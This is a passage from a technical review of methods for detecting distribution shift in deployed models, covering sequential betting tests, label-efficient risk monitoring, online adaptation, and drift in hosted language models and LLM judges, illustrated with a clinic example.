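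*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the work by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight tables, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again finds that changes in p(y|x) are the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts between places in three of the census tasks. It tries to supply missing context by using a language model to turn each row and background information about the place into a list of numbers for the predictor.

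This evidence has two limits for someone monitoring a model. First, the division of losses does not separate concept shift from label shift, which can also change p(y|x) but which an operator can often detect and correct without labels. Second, most of the comparisons are between places, while a monitor usually watches one place over time. In the table's only comparison over time, changed inputs caused most of the loss.

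The figures are, however, strong evidence against relying on inputs when a model moves to a new place. California and Puerto Rico differ in their inputs too, so a batch test would probably have raised an alarm. But the changed inputs explain only 11% of the loss, or about 1 point out of 10, so an estimate that assumed covariate shift could have led the operator to expect a small loss and keep using the model. The absence of an alarm from an input monitor is no better evidence of accuracy, since a pure concept shift wouldn't trigger one either.

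### How many labels a check needs

A random sample of labelled target inputs measures the error rate under any kind of shift. Garg and colleagues call such labelling prohibitively expensive, especially when the data keep changing. The cost depends on how small a loss the operator needs to detect. If the true error rate is e, the standard error of an estimate from n labels is

√(e(1 − e)/n)

which does not depend on how many pixels or columns each input has.

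Suppose the clinic's model had an error rate of 10% before the change in criteria. The clinic obtains new diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen patients and raises an alarm if the model is wrong about 16 or more of them. If the error rate is still 10%, the alarm is raised 4% of the time. If it has risen to 26%, as in the example where ATC still estimated 10%, the alarm is raised about 99% of the time. Smaller increases take more labels to detect reliably. An increase from 10% to 15% would trigger this alarm only about 43% of the time, but with 500 diagnoses and an alarm at 62 or more errors, the clinic would detect it about 96% of the time.

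With labels, an analyst can also identify what kind of shift has occurred. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, which tests separately for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y), p(y|x) and the joint distribution. The tests use the same kind of statistic, so the analyst can compare the sizes of the changes. This helps in choosing a correction, particularly when target labels are scarce.

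Which inputs to label depends on the purpose. To estimate accuracy, the clinic should choose patients at random, because a sample of unusual cases would overstate the problem. To improve the model, it may do better to focus on cases where p(y|x) seems to have changed. Liu and colleagues compared two ways to choose 250 examples from Puerto Rico to label. Labels from the group whose incomes differed most from the Californian pattern, mainly graduates in business and education jobs, improved accuracy more than labels from people chosen at random.

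## Monitoring a stream of data over time

A clinic that tests each day's batch of data for shift at the 5% significance level can expect about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365) if the data never shift. If the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%.

The Bonferroni correction would divide the threshold by 365, giving 0.00014, but this delays the detection of real shifts. If a shift moves each day's test statistic by 2.5 standard errors, the clinic would have an 80% chance of detecting it on any given day at the ordinary threshold. At the strict threshold, the chance is 13%, and detection takes about eight days on average.

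A clinic that monitors a model indefinitely can't divide its allowed error rate by the total number of tests, because that total has no limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated two ways to divide a fixed error rate among endless tests. The first halves the share for each successive test, so at an overall 5% level the thirtieth test would need a p-value below 0.00000000005. The resulting confidence bounds did not tighten as data accumulated. The second gives test number i a share proportional to 1/i², which worked better but still gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

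### How long should the window be?

A test on the last w days of data becomes more precise as w grows, but old data then dilute a new shift. If a shift moves a one-day average by s standard errors, then k days later (with k no greater than w) it has moved the w-day average by

s × k / √w

of that average's own standard errors. For a small shift with s = 1, a one-day window never gets beyond 1, which is too little for an alarm, while a 30-day window reaches 5.5 after 30 days. For a large shift with s = 4, the one-day window reaches 4 immediately and the 30-day window needs six days. The clinic doesn't know in advance which kind of shift it will face.

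Overlapping windows make false alarm rates harder to calculate. If a detector tests the latest 1,000 X-rays after each new arrival, consecutive tests share 999 of them, so if one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, found that detectors using single-test thresholds on overlapping windows had false alarm rates orders of magnitude below the nominal level. The operator then doesn't know the real rate and misses shifts that a properly set threshold would detect.

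### Betting that something has changed

Sequential tests remain valid however often the operator looks at the results. A common way to build one is to treat monitoring as gambling. The clinic starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that its model's error rate is above an allowed level ε. The bets are fair or unfavourable if the error rate is at or below ε, so a large gain is evidence that it has risen. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the money after t labelled examples as

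M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × ... × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The size of each bet, λ, may depend on earlier results but not on the one it is betting on.

With ε = 10% and λ = 2, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 and a right one by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 2.8 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Here are eight patients whose diagnoses have come back:

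| Patient | Model's answer | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Wrong | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Right | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | Right | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2.8 | 4.01 |
| 6 | Right | 0.8 | 3.21 |
| 7 | Wrong | 2.8 | 8.99 |
| 8 | Wrong | 2.8 | 25.18 |

The clinic raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, which happens at the eighth patient. If the error rate never exceeds 10%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This result, Ville's inequality (1939), holds because no rule for when to stop a fair game can raise the average result above the starting stake of 1. If the clinic stopped whenever it reached 20, and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1.

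The size of the bet affects how quickly the clinic detects a rise. If the error rate is 26%, as after the change in the criteria for pneumonia, the clinic typically reaches 20 after about 29 patients with a bet of 2. If the error rate is 15%, the same bet loses money on most runs because it is too large for such a small rise. With a bet of 0.5, the clinic would take about 250 patients to reach 20. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet as results come in.

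The clinic can also run such bets against every possible error rate at once. The rates against which its money has stayed below 20 form a range called a confidence sequence. If the true rate is constant, the range contains it at all times with 95% probability. With an ordinary confidence interval, the 95% probability applies only to a sample size fixed in advance.

### Shifts that come late

A gambler who keeps betting while nothing is wrong tends to lose. At an error rate of 10%, the bet of 2 typically leaves 0.00006 units after 100 patients. If the rate then rises to 26%, the clinic first has to win back its losses, so an alarm takes about 125 patients instead of 29.

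CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, avoids this by restarting. In its betting form, it resets the money to 1 whenever it falls below that level. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new game with one unit at every step and adds up the money from all of them. Both procedures eventually raise a false alarm, so their guarantee is weaker than the 5% limit. They control only the average run length, which is the average number of observations until a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 20, that average may be as low as 20 patients. To guarantee an average of 10,000, the clinic needs a threshold of 10,000, and detecting the rise to 26% then takes about 90 patients, however late the rise begins.

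*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the lifetime limit by dividing the original unit among many gamblers. Each gambler holds its share in cash until its own starting time, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. But its share is small, so for a shift after t₀ ordinary observations, the logarithm of the money has to grow by about ln t₀ more. If the clinic's rise came after 1,000 patients, this would add roughly 67 patients to the delay, while a constant bet would add more than 950. Liu and colleagues prove that any method with a lifetime limit on false alarms must have an added delay of this order. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, their detector found shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs two to five times faster than earlier betting detectors did. It bets on a score computed from each input, so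 it needs no labels.

Classical change-point theory usually assumed that the distributions before and after the change were known. The drift detectors of the 2000s worked without this assumption by comparing a model's recent errors with its earlier ones. Adaptive windowing, for example, keeps a window of recent data that grows while the data look stable, and discards the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that such detectors need labels and were often designed to trigger automatic retraining that takes few resources. An operator whose model takes many resources to retrain needs tighter control over false alarms.

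A betting-based monitor can also learn what to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly trains a classifier to separate recent data from older data and uses its prediction as the bet on the next item. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When the share of such reviews rose from 52% to 88%, this version learned the right question and detected the shift faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The guarantee on average run length holds only as the number of pre-shift examples grows large, but 30 were enough in the experiments.

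### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas ignore changes that leave the error roughly as it was. Their method works as follows:

1. Use labelled source data to compute an upper bound U on the model's source error.
2. As labels for new inputs arrive, update a lower bound L_t on the error in use, taken from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the largest rise the operator will tolerate.

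If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the loss is bounded and the observations are independent.

With 1,000 source examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained an upper bound on the source error about 2.5 points above the measured error. A clinic with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points would therefore raise an alarm only when the lower bound on its error in deployment passed 17.5%. A lasting error rate of 17% exceeds the tolerance but would probably never trigger the alarm. More labelled source data would bring the upper bound closer to the measured error.

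The labels may arrive late or in batches, and the operator needs only some of them. But if the labels are diagnoses that take three weeks, the earliest possible alarm comes three weeks after the shift. The labelled patients must also be representative of the rest.

In tests on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed a small network, though people would probably consider this the mildest corruption. When fog was added to CIFAR-10 photographs, only the thickest of three levels consistently lowered the coverage of prediction sets by more than the 5 points allowed. The method distinguished harmful changes from visible but tolerable ones.

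When the distribution keeps moving, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent rise. Suppose the clinic's model has an error rate of 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 26% after that. The average passes 17.5% after another 882 patients. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for 10,000 patients, it would take another 8,824. The clinic could start a new test at every step, as Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest, but then the guarantee would cover only the average run length. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the current risk ever exceeds the limit, so a brief rise counts as a violation even if the average stays low. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that varies inversely with the increase in loss.

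### Risk tracking with few labels or none

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, stretch a small supply of labels by having a second model label the remaining inputs. They correct its mistakes using the inputs that have both kinds of label:

estimated error = error by synthetic labels on unlabelled inputs + (true error − error by synthetic labels) on labelled inputs

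Suppose the clinic's model disagrees with the second model on 20% of 1,500 undiagnosed patients. Among 100 diagnosed patients, it disagrees with the second model on 13% and with the real diagnoses on 16%, so using the second model's labels understates the error rate by 3 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 20% gives an estimated error rate of 23%. The estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, and a good second model makes it more precise than an estimate from the 100 diagnoses alone.

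In an experiment with increasing noise, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. This method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor using only the labels. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In a question-answering task, better labelling models shortened the delay. The gains are modest. The researchers also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, and alarms would come later at 5%.

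Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no labels after launch. They train an error estimator on labelled source data to flag inputs that the deployed model will probably get wrong. Their bound is

share of errors in use ≥ share flagged in use − share wrongly flagged on source data

If the estimator flags 25% of new patients, and on source data it wrongly flagged 3% of all patients, then the model errs on at least 22% of new patients, before allowing for chance. This bound assumes that wrong flags are no more common in deployment than they were on source data. A scanner that makes easy X-rays look difficult would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm. Like other methods that don't use labels, this one cannot detect a change in diagnostic criteria.

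Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and applied them to other states and years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the estimated errors instead detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

Test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs, needs monitoring because the updates can damage the model. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use the model's own uncertainty to flag likely errors, and reset the threshold on labelled source data after each update. They assume that missed errors offset any increase in wrong flags. Under severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected a collapse in which the model gave every image the same label.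 The assumption held in most experiments, but it failed throughout for a non-adapting model under severe noise. Checking it requires labels for the incoming data, which the method is meant to do without.

### Adapting while the data keep changing

When the type of shift is known, an operator can correct the model continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. The fixed-batch estimators for label shift and covariate shift are too noisy for this on their own. If a clinic sees 20 patients a day and its model flags about 20% of them, a daily prevalence estimate based on the earlier error rates has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Pooling 30 days would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, but only if prevalence stayed the same for the month.

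*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats adapting to label shift as an online learning problem. After each step, the algorithm uses the confusion matrix to estimate the current loss without new labels, then adjusts the classifier's class weights. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed adjustment chosen in hindsight, and the average regret per step is guaranteed to shrink towards zero over time. But if pneumonia is common in winter and rare in summer, the best fixed adjustment may itself be poor in both seasons.

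*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with a better standard, the best choice at every step. The method estimates the changing class frequencies by online regression, which tracks a changing mean without needing the rate of change in advance. The gap between the method's performance and this standard, called dynamic regret, depends on how much the class frequencies change in total.

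Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, give a similar guarantee for covariate shift. Their algorithm runs several density-ratio estimators that use different lengths of history, and combines them according to their recent performance. It then retrains the predictor on the weighted source data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average excess risk is at most of the order of

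(V/T)^(1/3) + 1/√n

where T is the number of steps, V is the sum of all changes in the input distribution from one step to the next, and n is the number of labelled source examples. If V stays the same while T becomes eight times as large, the first term halves. If the inputs keep changing at the same rate, V grows with T and the first term does not shrink at all. More unlabelled data never reduces the second term.

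Under these guarantees, an algorithm will keep up with a shift of the assumed kind if the shift is slow enough. The model may still be inaccurate, because even the best available predictor may have a high error. The guarantees also don't cover concept shift, so an operator who adapts a model still needs occasional labels to check it.

### Seasons, repeated patients and slow drift

Some changes in a data stream are expected. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a skin-lesion model whose patients vary in age over the day. The model was trained on all ages, but any short batch differs from the training data, so a sensitive test could raise an alarm on every batch. They suggest giving the detector a context variable, here age, and testing only for differences that the variable cannot explain. The clinic could treat season the same way, provided its reference data cover a full year. However, the detector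 would no longer warn about changes in the context variable itself, so it would not report an unusual rise in the share of elderly patients even if the model did badly on them.

Correlated data can break the limit on false alarms. Suppose the clinic X-rays every patient twice, and the model is either right on both images or wrong on both. With the bet of 2, each patient multiplies the money by 2.8² = 7.84 if the model is wrong and by 0.8² = 0.64 if it is right. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 7.84 + 0.90 × 0.64 = 1.36, so the money grows on average and the 5% limit no longer applies. Betting once per patient restores the limit. Clustering is harder to remove when its cause is less obvious, such as a scanner that is badly adjusted for an afternoon.

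Detectors with a moving reference can miss slow drift. If accuracy falls by half a point each month, comparing each month with the previous one never shows a drop of more than half a point, even though the total loss reaches 12 points after two years. Conformal test martingales, which are built from bets on how each new score ranks among all earlier ones, have a similar weakness because shifted data gradually enter the comparison set. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they detected only sharp shifts consistently, and they responded similarly to harmless and harmful slow drift.

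A fixed reference set avoids this, but it is only a sample of the source distribution, so the detectors that Liu and colleagues build on apply a penalty to each bet for the resulting uncertainty. With 1,000 reference inputs and a standard 95% bound, an upward shift has to move the average rank from 50% to above 54.3% before the gambler can expect to win. Smaller shifts go undetected however long the monitoring lasts.

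### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that feedback on recent predictions is often incomplete as well as delayed. Labels are rarely missing at random, because the model's own output can determine which cases get labeled. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan. A clinic may order a confirming scan only for the patients its model flags.

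Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 80 of them along with 45 healthy patients. Scans of the flagged patients show that 36% of the flags are wrong. A shift then makes the model flag only 40 ill patients and 9 healthy ones. The recorded error falls to 18%, even though the model now misses 60 cases instead of 20. A sequential test on these labels would raise no alarm, since its guarantee applies only to the patients who get scanned.

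The clinic could scan a random 5% of the unflagged patients and count each as 20. This would take about 48 extra scans, find 3 of the 60 missed cases on average, and give an unbiased estimate of the total. The large weights make the estimate noisy, so an alarm would take longer to trigger than if every patient were scanned.

Treatment can also change the outcome used as the label. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record. Timans and colleagues cite an argument that a useful model should change outcomes in this way, so some shift is a sign that it works. Random scans don't solve this problem, because they can't show what would have happened without the treatment.

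## Shift in general-purpose language models

The developers of a pneumonia model can compare new X-rays with the ones it was trained on. The clinic might also use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to draft replies to patients' messages. The model's provider usually keeps the training data secret, patients can write about anything, and the output is text instead of one label from a fixed list.

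Two-sample tests still work because they can compare any two samples. The clinic can treat the messages from a reference period, such as its first month of use, as source data and compare later messages with them. An alarm then means that the later messages differ from those in the reference period, whether or not they resemble the training data. If the replies were already poor in that period, an unchanged distribution of messages is no evidence that the replies have improved.

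The corrections mostly don't apply to general-purpose language models, because BBSE needs a fixed list of classes for its confusion matrix and importance weighting needs labelled source examples. Language models that choose from a list of options are an exception. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors such models partly by comparing each option's frequency in a window of 50 decisions with its reference frequency, much as BBSE's test does.

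*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can affect the model, the documents and tools it uses, and its rules for refusing requests, as well as the prompts. The main changes call for different measurements:

| Change | In the terms used so far | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask different things | A change in p(x) | Compare new prompts with old ones |
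| The world moves past the training data | Concept shift | Ask questions whose answers have changed |
| The provider alters the model | The model changes, even if the data do not | Send the same prompts again and compare the outputs |

### Measuring prompt drift

The simplest method is to sort prompts into categories and test whether the counts have changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives a simulated example with five categories, in which a week's 3,000 prompts were enough to detect the shift almost every time. But this method can't detect changes within a category.

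Embeddings can reveal such changes. Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, describe a method from Amazon:

1. Shuffle the reference texts and the new texts, and divide each set into small batches.
2. Use an encoder such as BERT, an older language model, to turn each text into a list of numbers, and average the lists within each batch.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference averages and the new ones.
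4. Resample from the two sets combined to see how large the MMD gets by chance.
5. Pick out the texts behind the largest discrepancy, for inspection or retraining.

The researchers tested the method on a classifier that recognises sentences about shopping, using about three years of data grouped by month. Months with a larger MMD tended to have a lower AUC (correlation −0.65). The researchers conclude that the method can accurately predict a loss of performance, but this correlation accounts for only about 43% of the variation in AUC. The MMD also grew over the three years, so anything else that got worse with time could have produced a similar correlation.

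In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot queries from people who let researchers keep their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. They divided the English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods and compared them using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average, while earlier and later periods scored 0.54. In a small sample the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions.

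To measure the harm from older training data, researchers trained pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on WildChat prompts and replies. In each pair, one model's data ended some months before the test period, and the other's continued up to it. GPT-4o then judged their replies to prompts from the test period. The model with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties.

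The paper's 73% loss rate also includes comparisons between groups of users and between places, where the model trained on the wrong group or place lost about 88% of the time and won at most 2% of the time. Yet prompts from different user groups were more alike (a MAUVE score of 0.61) than prompts from different periods, so a larger MAUVE gap did not always mean a higher loss rate. Part of the reason may be that the two models in the time comparison were trained on overlapping periods. The results apply most directly to small models that a company trains on its own users' prompts, and less to the large models that most people use.

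Prompts may also change for reasons that have little to do with people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that a larger version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, contains a large number of automated-looking requests from after September 2024. Conversations that share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others make up 39% of the dataset. A test on these data could raise an alarm because a few programs had started sending the same template thousands of times.

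### When the world moves past the training data

A clinician who asks a chatbot for the criteria for sepsis may type the same words before and after the definition changes, so no test on prompts can detect that the answer is outdated. The clinic has to keep a list of questions whose answers have changed recently and check the chatbot's replies against current sources. If the chatbot looks up documents before it answers, the clinic should check those too, because an outdated guideline would also lead to an outdated answer.

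Giving the model up-to-date text does not always solve the problem. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Seegmiller and Preum, found that models' performance fell by up to 70% on questions about passages that had changed naturally since the version in the training data.

### Changes behind the same name

Most operators use a language model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's computers. The model name in the request may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

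*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published which version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model tested in the published safety evaluations. A fixed version number would not be enough to verify this, because a provider can still change the hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware.

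*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of changes between model versions, became well known for testing whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could tell if a number is prime. Between the March and June 2023 versions, GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

Critics said the study confused a change in format with a loss of ability, and its own data support them. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so its default answer was right about half the time. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version wrote four characters on average, usually just the answer, while the March version wrote 638. When the researchers didn't ask for reasoning, the March version was only 60% accurate, so most of the gap came from whether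 the model wrote out its steps. GPT-3.5 scored low in March for a similar reason. It often wrote "No" first and then reasoned its way to the correct answer. A format change can still break software that depends on the old format, but a new prompt may fix the problem without a new model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The comparison therefore could not show whether a provider had altered a model without saying so. *ChatLog* (2023) instead sent the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month.

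### Testing whether a service still gives the same outputs

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways. A test therefore has to compare distributions of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages.
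2. Collect about ten continuations per prompt from a reference and ten from the service, with the same settings. The reference can be a copy of the original model or the same service at an earlier date.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Use these counts as the kernel in the MMD.
5. Find the p-value with a permutation test, or by drawing more samples from the reference.

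For example, "The patient has a fever" and "The patient had a cough" match at three of five positions. If continuations match at 30% of positions within the reference set, 36% within the service's set and 29% between the two, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.08. The higher match rate within the service's set would mean its replies vary less than the original model's.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting changes, at a 5% false alarm rate. These changes included quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which alters word choices so that the provider can later recognise the text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation, from 32 to 16 bits.

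The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven of the 31 did, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, as the paper discloses.)

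A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but the difference may not matter to a user. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distances explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A pass does not guarantee that the model is the right one, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

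### Tracking hosted models over time

Repeating this test every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, according to Chauvin and colleagues, whereas their own method would cost 14 cents. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages with a permutation test. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, its AUROC was 92%, compared with 67% for model equality testing. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

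They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with published weights. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints are counted as closed models, the rate is about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

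For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely, because a small change in the model can then alter which one appears. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead send 800 short requests at each check and compare embeddings of the replies. In controlled tests, their monitor detected a new model, new software or quantisation at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In November 2025, it raised an alarm at nearly every check of one provider's copy of the Kimi K2 model, but never for the copy that the model's developer hosted. Another provider confirmed that an alarm in December matched a switch of hardware after a machine failed. The researchers run this monitor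 as a public service, so they have an interest in its success.

Reasoning settings can also hide a change in a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately altered the behaviour of two small models. Letting the models reason for a few hundred tokens before each answer hid most of the change. Since operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, the paper recommends testing with it both on and off.

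An operator can also monitor real outputs instead of replies to fixed prompts. Zhou and colleagues applied their betting-based monitor to an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitor detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The version that proposes yes-or-no questions showed that clinicians made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary text after the update. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe also said its notes had improved, so this alarm signalled a change for the better.

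### Grading outputs with a second model

Operators need a measure of quality to decide whether a change is an improvement, but a patient's message has no single correct reply. Many therefore use a second language model as a judge, which scores each reply against written criteria. A sequential test can then monitor the scores over time.

If the average score falls, either the replies have got worse or the judge has changed, since the judge is usually a hosted model too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these apart:

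1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of replies, called anchors.
2. During monitoring, the current judge regularly scores one of the anchors again.
3. One betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors. Another tracks the quality of new replies.
4. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the other test, the method attributes the drift to the judge. If only the other test raises an alarm in that time, it attributes the drift to the system.

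The method works because the anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can alter their scores. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected judge drift in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. When he made the judge's instructions stricter, it was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary test on a rolling window raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. If the judge and the system change at about the same time, however, Li's method attributes the change only to the judge and may hide a real decline in the system.

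Anchors also can't show when an unchanged judge is grading new kinds of cases badly. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift too. If patients start asking about a new drug, the judge may approve wrong replies about it while still scoring the old anchors correctly.

Detecting this requires new human scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company system in which people check about 300 items a week, with extra weight on new products. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority of human raters is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. If raters agree with the majority 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the judge needs 82%. In a harder week, with an average of 84% and a standard deviation of 6 points, it needs only 72%. This avoids penalising the judge for difficult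 cases, but it also lets a worse judge pass when vague criteria make people disagree.

Averages can also hide a problem limited to one topic. In Li's simulations, a single test covering all topics never detected a mild decline in quality on one topic, but separate tests for each topic did.

### Failing loudly in words

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write "I don't know." It can also give a probability with its answer. A language model fails loudly when its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy. This is hard to achieve when the world has changed since training. If a model was trained before sepsis was redefined, nothing in its training data would make it less confident in the old definition, though it can still warn that its information may be out of date.

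*SHIFT-JEV* therefore decides when a model should abstain by combining several signals that do not require the model to describe its uncertainty in words. They include the probabilities of the options, the distance between the input's embedding and familiar ones, and how much probability the model gives to answers outside the permitted list. For its smallest model, they also include whether the decision changes when the options are reordered.

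It is still unclear how well current models state their uncertainty under shift. Gao, Chauvin, Leshin and their colleagues tested whether the outputs of hosted models had changed, and Seegmiller and Preum measured which reply a judge preferred. Neither kind of result shows whether a model's stated confidence still matches its accuracy after a shift.

The clinic could check this with a modest number of labels. It would ask the model to give a probability with each factual answer, then have staff check 200 answers with a stated confidence of about 90%, half from the reference month and half from a later month. If 90 of the first 100 and 70 of the second 100 were correct, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The stated probabilities alone would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

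## How companies monitor models and respond to alarms

Companies that run machine learning models use few of the methods described so far. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who looked after models for advertising, banking, self-driving cars and other uses. The engineers preferred training a new model on fresh data to using techniques designed to reduce errors under shift. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mainly in banking, financial technology and online retail. None of the practitioners used the causal graphs or statistical models of expected events that researchers had proposed for explaining shifts. Most teams do monitor their models, but they mainly look for broken data.

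### What teams watch

A company's model is usually one step in a chain of data processing. For example, a music streaming service might predict which subscribers will cancel. Its raw tables store payments and listening events, and scheduled jobs turn these into features, such as hours listened in the past week. The model uses each subscriber's features to estimate the probability of cancelling, and a rule uses that probability to choose an action, such as offering a discount. Leest and colleagues recorded what teams measure along this chain.

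| Point in the chain | Typical measurements | Focus groups (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tables | Row counts, missing values | 2 |
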